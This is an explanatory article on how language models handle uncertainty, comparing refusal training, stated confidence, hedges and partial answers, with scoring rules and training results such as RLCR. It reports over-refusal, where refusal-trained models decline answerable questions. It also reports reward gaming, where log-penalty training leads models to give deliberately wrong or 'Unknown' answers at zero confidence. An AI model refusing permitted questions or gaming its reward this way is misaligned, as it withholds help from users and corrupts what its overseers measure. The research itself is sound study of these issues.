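# Stated confidence and partial answers as alternatives to refusing when a language model is unsure

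## Why refusing when unsure throws away correct answers

A large language model will produce an answer to almost any question, including questions whose answer it never reliably learned. One common remedy is to train the model to decline when it is unsure. Researchers call this abstention; the plainer word is refusal. The alternatives to it keep the answer and attach a signal of doubt, or give only the part the model is sure of. (Refusing a harmful request is a different matter with different causes.)

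Suppose a reader asks a model a hundred questions about obscure facts, such as which American television station first broadcast the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*, and the model's best answer is right 60% of the time. If the model answers flatly, the reader gets 60 correct answers and 40 confident errors, which are wrong statements made without any sign of doubt. If it refuses, the reader avoids the 40 errors but also loses the 60 correct answers. If it hedges ("probably this station, but I'm only about 60% sure"), the reader gets all hundred answers. The reader still doesn't know which 40 are wrong, but knows to check each answer before relying on it and can start the search from the answer given.

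In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use a 60% case like this one to argue for hedging, and propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors. Their argument requires the "60%" in the text to have a basis. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in the model's answer. Intrinsic confidence is how sure the model is, judged by its behaviour. If it answers the same question ten times, naming one station six times and others four times, its intrinsic confidence in that station is about 60%. Yona and colleagues call it faithful uncertainty when the two match for each answer. Neither kind of confidence guarantees that an answer is right, since a model can name the same wrong station all ten times.

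A single confidence score is of little use for a long answer, so researchers split the text into atomic claims, each containing one checkable piece of information. "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu in 1961" contains two such claims, the place and the year, and a model may assign high confidence to one and low confidence to the other.

### How models learn to refuse

Supervised finetuning continues a model's training on example questions paired with the response it should imitate. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a model to refuse using this method. The model first answers every question in a training set. Researchers then keep the answers to the questions it gets right and make "I don't know" the response to imitate for those it gets wrong.

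R-Tuning, a widely used version of the recipe, tries each question only once. It therefore labels about forty in every hundred of the 60% questions "unknown" and the other sixty "known", though the model may know both groups equally well. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls this a static conflict, in which questions with similar internal representations get opposite labels. It also describes a dynamic conflict, in which finetuning changes what the model knows, so a question can become answerable during training while its target remains "I don't know". Both conflicts lead the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

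Cleaner labels help somewhat. An and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations and kept only the quarter of the questions furthest from its boundary between known and unknown. For the open-weight model Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised a combined score for answering known questions and refusing unknown ones from 74.4 to 77.1. The gain is small, so noisy labels are probably only part of the problem.

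Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, making the better response more likely relative to the worse. A pair might rank the correct answer above a refusal for a question the model can answer, and a refusal above a wrong answer for one it can't. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, cites two research groups that found supervised finetuning increased incorrect refusals and used preference optimisation to counter this.

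In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, each response is scored with a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines TruthRL, a method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher only when *p* is below 50%. Under this reward, a model that could accurately estimate its chance of being right would answer the television question.

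In practice, models do not estimate their odds of being correct that accurately. Zhang and colleagues ran TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method, on three open-weight models and three question sets, and compared each refusal with the model's answer before training. On average, 84% of the refusals were on questions the model had previously got wrong, and about 16% replaced a correct answer. They also applied a filter to the original models, without TruthRL training. It withheld the answers whose meaning varied most across repeated samples, as measured by semantic entropy. At the same number of refusals, 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. TruthRL made the models better at answering, but no better than the filter at choosing which answers to withhold.

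Training a model to refuse can work much worse on questions unlike those the method was designed for. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on 1,000 questions, some of them unanswerable, and includes two models finetuned for refusal with a method called Trust-Align. The smaller refused 395 answerable questions and the larger 401. The models they were finetuned from had answered 43% and 52% of those questions correctly. The finetuned models did refuse more of the unanswerable questions, but on the questions they still attempted, they were about as accurate as the original models (52% against 50% for the smaller, 57% against 61% for the larger).

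### Calibration is not enough

A model with honest percentages may still be unable to refuse only its wrong answers. To do that, it must give wrong answers lower percentages than right ones, which honest percentages do not guarantee.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy across many answers. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues show the difference with a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so any refusal threshold keeps every answer or refuses every answer. A model that gave 100% confidence to 60 correct answers and 0% to 40 wrong ones would be just as well calibrated, and could refuse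 the wrong answers without losing any correct ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The constant-60% model ties every time, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. A model that gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

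### The utility tax

Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to measure what is lost when a model that can't perfectly tell its correct answers from its wrong ones refuses when unsure. They call this loss the utility tax, which is the share of correct answers the model gives up by refusing to reach a target error rate.

The researchers generated 25,000 synthetic answers, 75% correct and 25% wrong, without using a language model, and drew a confidence score for each. Scores for correct answers came from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which leans towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards low ones. They chose these shapes to resemble confidence profiles that others had measured on real models. The two distributions overlap heavily, with an AUROC of 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with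 the accuracy observed among answers with similar scores, without reversing the ranking. This made calibration nearly perfect, so any remaining loss had to come from the overlap. Finally, they moved a refusal threshold from 0 to 1 and counted the correct and wrong answers kept at each setting.

Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of questions discarded 52% of the correct answers. Per hundred questions, the model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 refused, and it would have answered 39 of those 59 correctly. At an AUROC of 0.85, reaching the same error rate discards about 28% of the correct answers, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or more.

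These numbers come from invented data, but the exact shape of the curves matters little at this target. With two bell curves of equal width instead, the losses at the three AUROC values are roughly 52%, 27% and 7%. Two other choices affect the numbers a great deal.

One factor is how much the developer wants to reduce the error rate. Going from 25% to 5% means removing four in five wrong answers, and removing the last of these also removes many correct answers given with similar confidence. With the original distributions, a threshold *t* on the raw scores keeps a fraction (1 − *t*)^1.3 of the wrong answers and drops a fraction *t*^1.8 of the correct ones. Halving the errors would therefore remove only about 20% of the correct answers.

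The other is that Yona and colleagues calculate the 5% over all questions, including refused ones. Of the 41 answers the reader sees, 5 are wrong, or 12%. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting errors only among answered questions. For the simulated model to reach 5% on that measure, *t* has to rise to about 0.985, which throws away some 97% of the correct answers. The exact figure deserves little weight because it depends on the extreme tail of an invented distribution. Still, for a reader who wants each answer given to be dependable, the published 52% understates how many correct answers are lost.

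The simulation also keeps the answers fixed and gives refusals no value. Real training can improve the answers, as TruthRL did.

### How well real models discriminate

How many correct answers are lost then depends on the AUROC of actual models. Yona and colleagues report a range of 0.70 to 0.85 from published work on factual questions. In one of the studies they cite, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Those models are now old, and newer measurements fall both above and below that range.

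Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 recent models to answer 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The AUROC of the stated confidence ranged from 0.50, for a very small Google model, to 0.81, for Claude Opus 4.6. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.90 for the best two of six systems on 1,273 questions. The best system put at least 90% on 877 of its answers, and only 15 of those were wrong. Both tests gave the models a list of possible answers, which they wouldn't have when a reader asks about a television station.

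In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 on open trivia questions, just by asking for a confidence along with each answer. If that held generally, the tax would nearly vanish. But the test had only 99 questions, of which DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 eight, so a few more or fewer errors would change the results considerably. The questions were also easy for these models, whereas Yona and colleagues are concerned with rare facts.

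A signal for spotting errors can also work well on average but poorly on some answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looks only at answers to which a model gave at least 95% confidence. On these answers, the best signal it tested had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. For one model, refusing the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy only from 73.8% to 79.3%.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to do much better, but they also discuss the opposing view, that models encode the truth internally and researchers need better tools to read it out. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that opposing view. It compares two ways of choosing which answers to release from a fixed set of TriviaQA answers by the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. A calibrated filter, based on the model's own judgement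 of whether each answer was true, released 20% of them, and 23% of those were wrong. A separately trained selector released 31%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the filter had been withholding correct answers that a better ranking could recover. On a second question set, which the selector had not trained on, the selector scored worse than refusing everything.

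The strongest commercial models still differ in how often they hold back an answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a late-2026 benchmark of factual recall, publishes accuracy, a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) and the share of non-correct responses that are errors. These figures imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right and 22% wrong, and refused or partly answered the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and refused or partly answered roughly 37%. The nine-point gap in correct answers doesn't measure what Gemini loses by holding back, because the two models also differ in what they know. The scores also don't show how many of the questions Gemini refused or partly answered it would have got right.

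## When to refuse, when to hedge and when to answer in part

An unsure model can do more than answer or refuse. Suppose someone asks when and where a little-known composer was born. The model is about 60% sure of the date, 12 March 1874, and 95% sure of both the decade and the city, Graz. It could respond in any of the following ways, listed roughly in order of how much each asserts.

| Response | Example | What the reader gets |
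|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | "In Graz, on 12 March 1874." | Everything, with no warning about the date |
| Answer with a number | "In Graz, on 12 March 1874 (about 60% sure of the date)." | Everything, with the odds on the date |
| Answer with a verbal hedge | "In Graz, probably on 12 March 1874." | Everything, with a looser warning |
| Less specific answer | "In Graz, in the 1870s." | A safer statement, without the best guess |
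| Answer with gaps | "In Graz. I'm not sure of the date." | The city only |
| Refusal | "I don't know." | Nothing |

A model that is unsure of a claim can keep it and add a numerical confidence or a verbal hedge, or it can make the claim less specific until it no longer needs a warning. The two work well together, as in "in Graz in the 1870s, possibly on 12 March 1874", which separates the guess from what the model is sure of.

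### A scoring rule for when to answer

The best response depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the benefit of a correct one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026), Kalai and colleagues propose a rule for scoring models that reflects this comparison. They would add an instruction to each test question to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

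If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 points for 0.75, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at two-thirds.)

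For the composer's date of birth, *p* is 0.6. If a user's threshold is 0.75, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should refuse. If the threshold is 0.5, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2, so the model should answer. A model that can only refuse or answer without stating its confidence will fail one of these users. If it gives the date and marks it "60%", the first user can ignore the date, which scores 0, the same as a refusal, and the second can use it and gain 0.2.

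"Probably" is less useful than a number, because the first user can't tell whether it means more or less than 75%. The number also has to match how often the answers are right. If dates marked "60%" were right only 40% of the time, the second user would lose 0.2 on average by trusting them.

The rule can also favour a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues want the model to give the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident, which they call behavioural calibration. At a threshold of 0.9, the model's confidence in the exact date is too low, but its confidence in "in the 1870s" is high enough. The points alone don't determine how vague the model should be, since "in the nineteenth century" would also score 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, and that their scheme treats small and large errors alike.

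A single confidence threshold also has limits when applied to a long answer as a whole. To fit biographies into their scheme, Kalai and colleagues would count one as an error if it contained even one falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. If a biography has 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the model should then refuse to write it, although 19 of the claims would be correct on average. If the model applied the same threshold to each claim separately, it would keep all 20.

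Most benchmarks in effect set *t* to zero. When a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but it could still score a refusal below a fair answer containing a hallucination. A developer who wants to top these rankings therefore has a reason to train a model to guess.

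Some human exams, such as India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so in advance. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the same way, because otherwise no single model is best for everyone. The factual-recall results from Artificial Analysis illustrate this. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right, but Gemini 4 Carbon got far fewer wrong. With no penalty for errors Claude wins, and with a penalty of one point Gemini wins by about 54 to 46. The order changes at a threshold of roughly 0.35, if refusals and partial answers both score zero. (Whether models obey a threshold written into the question is a separate matter.)

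### When refusing is the better choice

The case for hedging assumes that someone will notice the hedge and act on it, which is risky to assume when an error could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Answering "It looks like ibuprofen" breaks the rules despite the mild hedge, and so does "I can't answer that." OpenAI wants the model to explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication, which avoids a guess and gives the user a way to get an answer.

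Hedges can also get lost when software uses the answer. OpenAI notes that developers often pass a model's output to an application that needs a precise format. If a field accepts only a drug dose, the model can't add "probably", and the program would treat the dose as certain. A developer can add a confidence field and tell the program what to do when confidence is low. Without that field, it is safer for an unsure model to leave the dose blank.

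Yona and colleagues also propose that software agents with tools such as web search look up what they are unsure of, and weigh what they find against their own confidence when the two conflict. This could let an agent answer questions it would otherwise refuse. But a search may not settle the question, and the agent must then still refuse, hedge or guess.

People can drop a hedge as easily as programs can. A reader may ignore it or copy the claim without it, and if the claim is wrong, everyone who sees the copy gets an error stated with confidence. One risk OpenAI lists is that a model gives inaccurate, damaging information about a person and social media then amplifies it. A less specific answer, such as "born in the 1870s", works better here because the caution is part of the claim and gets copied with it.

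The scoring rule can show how much the value of a hedge depends on readers' responses. Suppose a hedged answer delivers a fraction *a* of the usual benefit when it is right and does a fraction *b* of the usual harm when it is wrong. For the composer's date and the user with the 0.75 threshold, hedging then scores 0.6*a* − 1.2*b*. That beats a refusal only if *b* is less than half of *a*, so the hedge must reduce the harm from wrong answers much more than it reduces the benefit from right ones. If the user ignores the hedge, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the score is −0.6, the same as for a flat answer. The user with the 0.5 threshold is better off with the hedged answer than with a refusal, even when ignoring the hedge.

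Some guesses aren't worth making, even for a careful reader. Another of OpenAI's examples is the MD5 hash, a 32-character string computed from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model may give it from memory. Asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash introduced with "I believe" breaks the rules, though less badly than one stated without a hedge. The reader could check such a guess only by computing the hash, which would give the answer anyway. A guessed television station is more useful because checking a named station is usually easier than finding the right one from scratch.

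A refusal may also lose very little correct content. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work by Kalai and colleagues, describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's PhD dissertation. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Hedging would have been more honest, but answering "I don't know" to a question like this loses almost nothing.

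### Hallucination as confident error

Yona and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if the model states it confidently. They regard a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a possibility still under investigation rather than for knowing everything.

Yona and colleagues also argue that faithful hedging is an easier goal than eliminating errors, because a model's wording has to match only its own internal state rather than the facts, and developers can estimate that state without knowing the correct answer. They acknowledge that current models are still far from hedging faithfully in a reliable way.

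One objection is that the new definition relabels errors without removing them. If a model hedges a hundred answers at 60% confidence, about 40 are hallucinations under the usual definition and none are under the new one. A developer could even reach zero by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer. Faithful uncertainty rules that out because it applies to each answer separately, but it doesn't remove the 40 errors.

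The complaint is right about the number of errors, but hedging gives the reader a chance to check a doubtful answer before relying on it. How much this helps depends on *b*, the share of a confident error's harm that a hedged error still does. Counting only confident errors as hallucinations in effect sets *b* to zero. OpenAI's rules rank a hedged wrong answer below no answer, which implies that *b* is above zero. A developer who adopts the new definition should therefore also publish the number of hedged errors, since the hallucination rate could fall simply because the model hedges more.

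Hedging also can't flag errors the model is sure of. If it names the same wrong station ten times out of ten, faithful uncertainty requires it to sound confident. Yona and colleagues call these errors honest mistakes, but still count them as hallucinations and say that only more knowledge will fix them. They may be common, since about a quarter of one model's most confident answers in *The Alignment Paradox* were wrong.

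Yona and colleagues reply to three further objections, one of which is that work on expressing uncertainty could draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They answer that the two goals complement each other, and that developers already have strong reasons to improve models' knowledge. The second point is convincing, because models get no credit on most benchmarks for admitting doubt.

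The commercial objection, that users may prefer decisive answers and take constant hedging for incompetence, is harder to dismiss. Yona and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for hedges in creative work, and that in a long answer a model can flag a single date or line of code without getting in the way. Their reply doesn't cover short factual questions, where a hedge may apply to the whole answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show the commercial pressure. In March 2026 the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback. But the update targeted unnecessary caveats and also toned down overly declarative wording, so it doesn't show that users dislike informative hedges.

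The remaining objection is that researchers should keep looking for better probes, which are tools for reading out the truth that models may encode internally. Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation of truth covers the whole range of rare facts. They also say that usable confidence signals exist today, and that reasoning models express their confidence better than earlier models did, even though they hallucinate more. There is little need to choose between improving probes and using stated confidence. A better probe would reduce the number of correct answers lost to refusals, and it would make hedges more informative because fewer answers would come with an unhelpful 60% confidence.

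### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of an unsure model

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should be more explicit about its uncertainty when the answer is more doubtful or an error could cause more harm. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

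That ranking doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, so it doesn't determine how likely an answer must be before the model should offer it. The suggested wording comes closer to a rule. The model should say something like "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has one with a decent chance of being wrong. OpenAI therefore wants the model to offer its guess in most cases.

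Under this guidance, the model gives a percentage only if the user or developer asks for one. This makes conversation more natural. Kalai and colleagues also find that numerical confidence can sound unnatural, giving the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. The drawback is that users who need different levels of confidence all get the same "I think".

OpenAI also allows less specific answers. If a user asks how many species of megafauna (large animals) died out in the last ice age, the model may say "over 100" or "100-150", but saying "127" breaks the rules. When much of a response is doubtful, the model can add a qualifier beside the doubtful part or at the end.

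A model also breaks the rules if it gives up too early, for example by answering a hard competition maths problem with "This question is too hard for me". OpenAI is more lenient with a model that tries, fails and admits it, or that gives a wrong solution but points out the assumption it wasn't sure of. All of these rules are guidelines, the lowest level of authority in the document, so users and developers can override them. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the document again, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

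Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude models, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. The second requirement is close to faithful uncertainty, and Claude would also break it by hedging an answer it is sure of. The document gives no ranking and no suggested phrases.

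Anthropic treats deliberately vague answers as dishonest when their purpose is to avoid controversy or placate someone. An imprecise answer such as "in the 1870s" is acceptable if Claude is sure only of the decade. The closest guidance on answers with gaps is about tasks that Claude helps with only in part. In those cases, Claude should make clear what it is leaving out and not present a weaker response as its best.

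Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

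## Training short answers that state a confidence

Before training a model to write "60%" or "probably" beside an answer, a developer has to decide whether that confidence should match the chance that the answer is correct or the model's consistency, meaning how often it gives the same answer when asked again. The choice matters most when the model repeats the same error every time, because its stated confidence should then be low if the target is correctness but high if the target is consistency.

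### Correctness or consistency

Measuring consistency takes only the model and the question. The researcher samples *k* further answers and counts how many contradict the original answer *A*:

conf(*A*) = 1 − (number of the *k* answers that contradict *A*) / *k*

In the television station example, if four of ten answers contradict the original answer, the confidence is 0.6. A vaguer answer, such as "a station in Texas", lowers the confidence only if it rules out the original.

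The wording needs a score on the same scale. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposed decisiveness, which is how certain an assertion sounds given the hedges around it. In practice another language model reads the answer and rates it from 0 to 1. The faithfulness of a response with *n* assertions is one minus the average gap between the two scores:

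*F* = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |dec(*A*) − conf(*A*)|

If the model's confidence is 0.6, naming the station without a hedge (decisiveness 1) scores 0.6. Saying "it was likely this station" scores 0.95 if readers take "likely" to mean 65%.

A plain average of *F* would be too high for a model that always sounds certain if its questions were easy. Researchers therefore group the answers into ten bands by consistency, average *F* within each band and then average the bands to get the conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The cMFG is 1 when the wording always fits the consistency. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its *F* equals its consistency and the bands run evenly from 0 to 1.

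Consistency has the practical advantage of needing no answer key, but it may depend on how a model's intrinsic confidence is estimated. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three ways of estimating it and found that they gave different measures of faithfulness for the same reasoning. A model trained to match one estimate could therefore look unfaithful by another.

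Training a model's stated confidence to match whether its answers are correct requires questions with known answers. But it can teach the model to state low confidence in a wrong answer it gives repeatedly, provided that something in its internal state indicates the error.

### Finetuning on hedged answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, finetuned GPT-3 to state a confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so a correct answer such as "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 was bad at two-digit multiplication. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidences were better than a constant guess on questions with several correct answers, but only as good as a constant guess on multiplication and division. Lin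 and colleagues considered reinforcement learning more principled but chose finetuning partly because it was easier to do through OpenAI's interface.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, made consistency the target instead. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training data from the model's own answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each question, at the model's natural probabilities rather than always taking the likeliest wording.
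2. Compare each answer with the other nine, using a small model that detects contradictions, to get its consistency.
3. Look up a matching hedge in a table based on studies of how people interpret such words. "Likely" covers 0.55 to 0.70, for example, and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90.
4. Add the hedge, either by having another language model weave it into the answer or by appending a sentence such as "It is likely."
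5. Finetune the original model on the hedged answers.

Training on all ten answers should let the model learn to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer. If six of the ten answers name one station, six of the ten training examples do too. Each of those six agrees with five of the other nine answers, a consistency of 0.56, so each includes the word "likely".

Eikema and colleagues applied this to three open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,654 questions from PopQA, a hard set of factual questions such as who directed a given film. The original models scored 0.52 to 0.53 on cMFG, close to the score for always sounding certain. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.55–0.59. Finetuning with woven-in hedges raised it to 0.71–0.79, while appended hedges did less well. The largest model, OLMo2 13B, also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question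 sets it hadn't trained on.

Finetuning changed the answers themselves a little. When OLMo2 13B was trained to weave hedges into its answers, its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. Eikema and colleagues also sampled twenty answers per question before and after finetuning and grouped them by meaning. The two sets differed only slightly more than two batches sampled from the original model.

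The hedges at the bottom of the scale are a bigger problem for readers because they read as denials rather than weak guesses. Of the finetuned model's 932 PopQA answers, 34% used "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." These hedges match low consistency, but if the named person is the right one, the response is confidently wrong. The accuracy test can't detect this error because it checks only whether the correct name appears in the response. "My best guess is Roger Michell, but I'm very unsure" would express the same doubt without denying the answer.

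The method can also lower accuracy. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, applied it to two other models and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics. Llama3.1-8B's average accuracy stayed at 31%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 55% to 38%.

When the model's answers change, the hedges also go out of date, just as the "I don't know" labels do in refusal training. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem because it scores the answers the model gives during training.

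Liu and colleagues trained models towards consistency. Their models write a confidence after each sentence, and the researchers also use the answers sampled for training to measure consistency. The reward combines faithfulness, correctness, calibration and format. The model also predicts how faithful its stated confidences are, and training gives extra weight to faithful responses when that prediction is accurate.

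Training on 2,000 PopQA questions raised Qwen3-8B's faithfulness across the ten datasets from 0.54 to 0.83 on a revised version of cMFG, and its accuracy from 55% to 57%. GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness, even with a prompt designed to improve its hedging. Without the extra weighting, Qwen3-8B's faithfulness reached only 0.51. Liu and colleagues used the model's self-assessments to pick the training questions, and when they picked questions at random instead, accuracy fell to 23%. Because the reward includes correctness, these results don't show what training on consistency alone would do.

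### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* whatever confidence it states, so the reward does not train it to state a confidence that matches *p*.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This gap is the Brier score, long familiar from weather forecasting. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². The expected reward is

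*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

In the last form, any gap between *q* and *p* lowers the expected reward, so the model does best by stating *p* itself. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and the Brier score is one. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

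Suppose the model is 60% sure that the composer was born on 12 March 1874. It earns 0.36 on average if it gives that date with a stated confidence of 60%, and 0.27 if it states 90%. If it gives another date that has a 20% chance of being right, it earns at most 0.04 on average.

Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score adds ln *q* to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − *q*) to the reward for a wrong one. It too is best when *q* equals *p*, but the expected reward is then

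*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and honestly marking it 0%, which scores ln 1, or 0. An honest attempt beats that only when *p* is above about 0.65, so even when asked for the composer's date, the model would score higher with a deliberately wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At any stated confidence *q*, the penalty on a correct answer may exceed the penalty on a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being correct. The Brier score meets this condition because the difference is (1 − *q*)² − *q*² = 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds the bonus of 1, but the log score fails it because the difference grows without limit as *q* approaches 0. The size of the penalty also matters, since doubling the Brier penalty makes the best expected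 reward *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, and this is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 0.5.

Whether training leads models to this loophole depends on the task. Damani and colleagues tried a toy task in which a model predicts the next draw from an unknown distribution and may give an invalid answer. When trained with the log penalty, the model gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy but perfect calibration. With the Brier penalty, it got 34% right. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several supplied paragraphs, the model trained with the log penalty did not collapse in this way and scored 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

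In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the loophole on realistic questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. With a plain correctness reward, it got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. With the log penalty added, it got 20% and 2%. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on difficult maths problems, though it lost only a few points on an easier set. Rewards for calibration alone brought accuracy close to zero on every dataset.

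By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reward intended to replace refusals with stated confidence can therefore train a model to refuse. Tan and colleagues found no such loss when they cut the log penalty to about a fifth of its size, or when they used RLCR's reward.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and with ordinary reinforcement learning, on either HotpotQA or maths problems. They removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer many HotpotQA training questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. In RLCR, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and then states its confidence.

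The table gives the result for ordinary reinforcement learning first and RLCR second. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy within each band of similar confidence, averaged across bands with each band weighted by its number of answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
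| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

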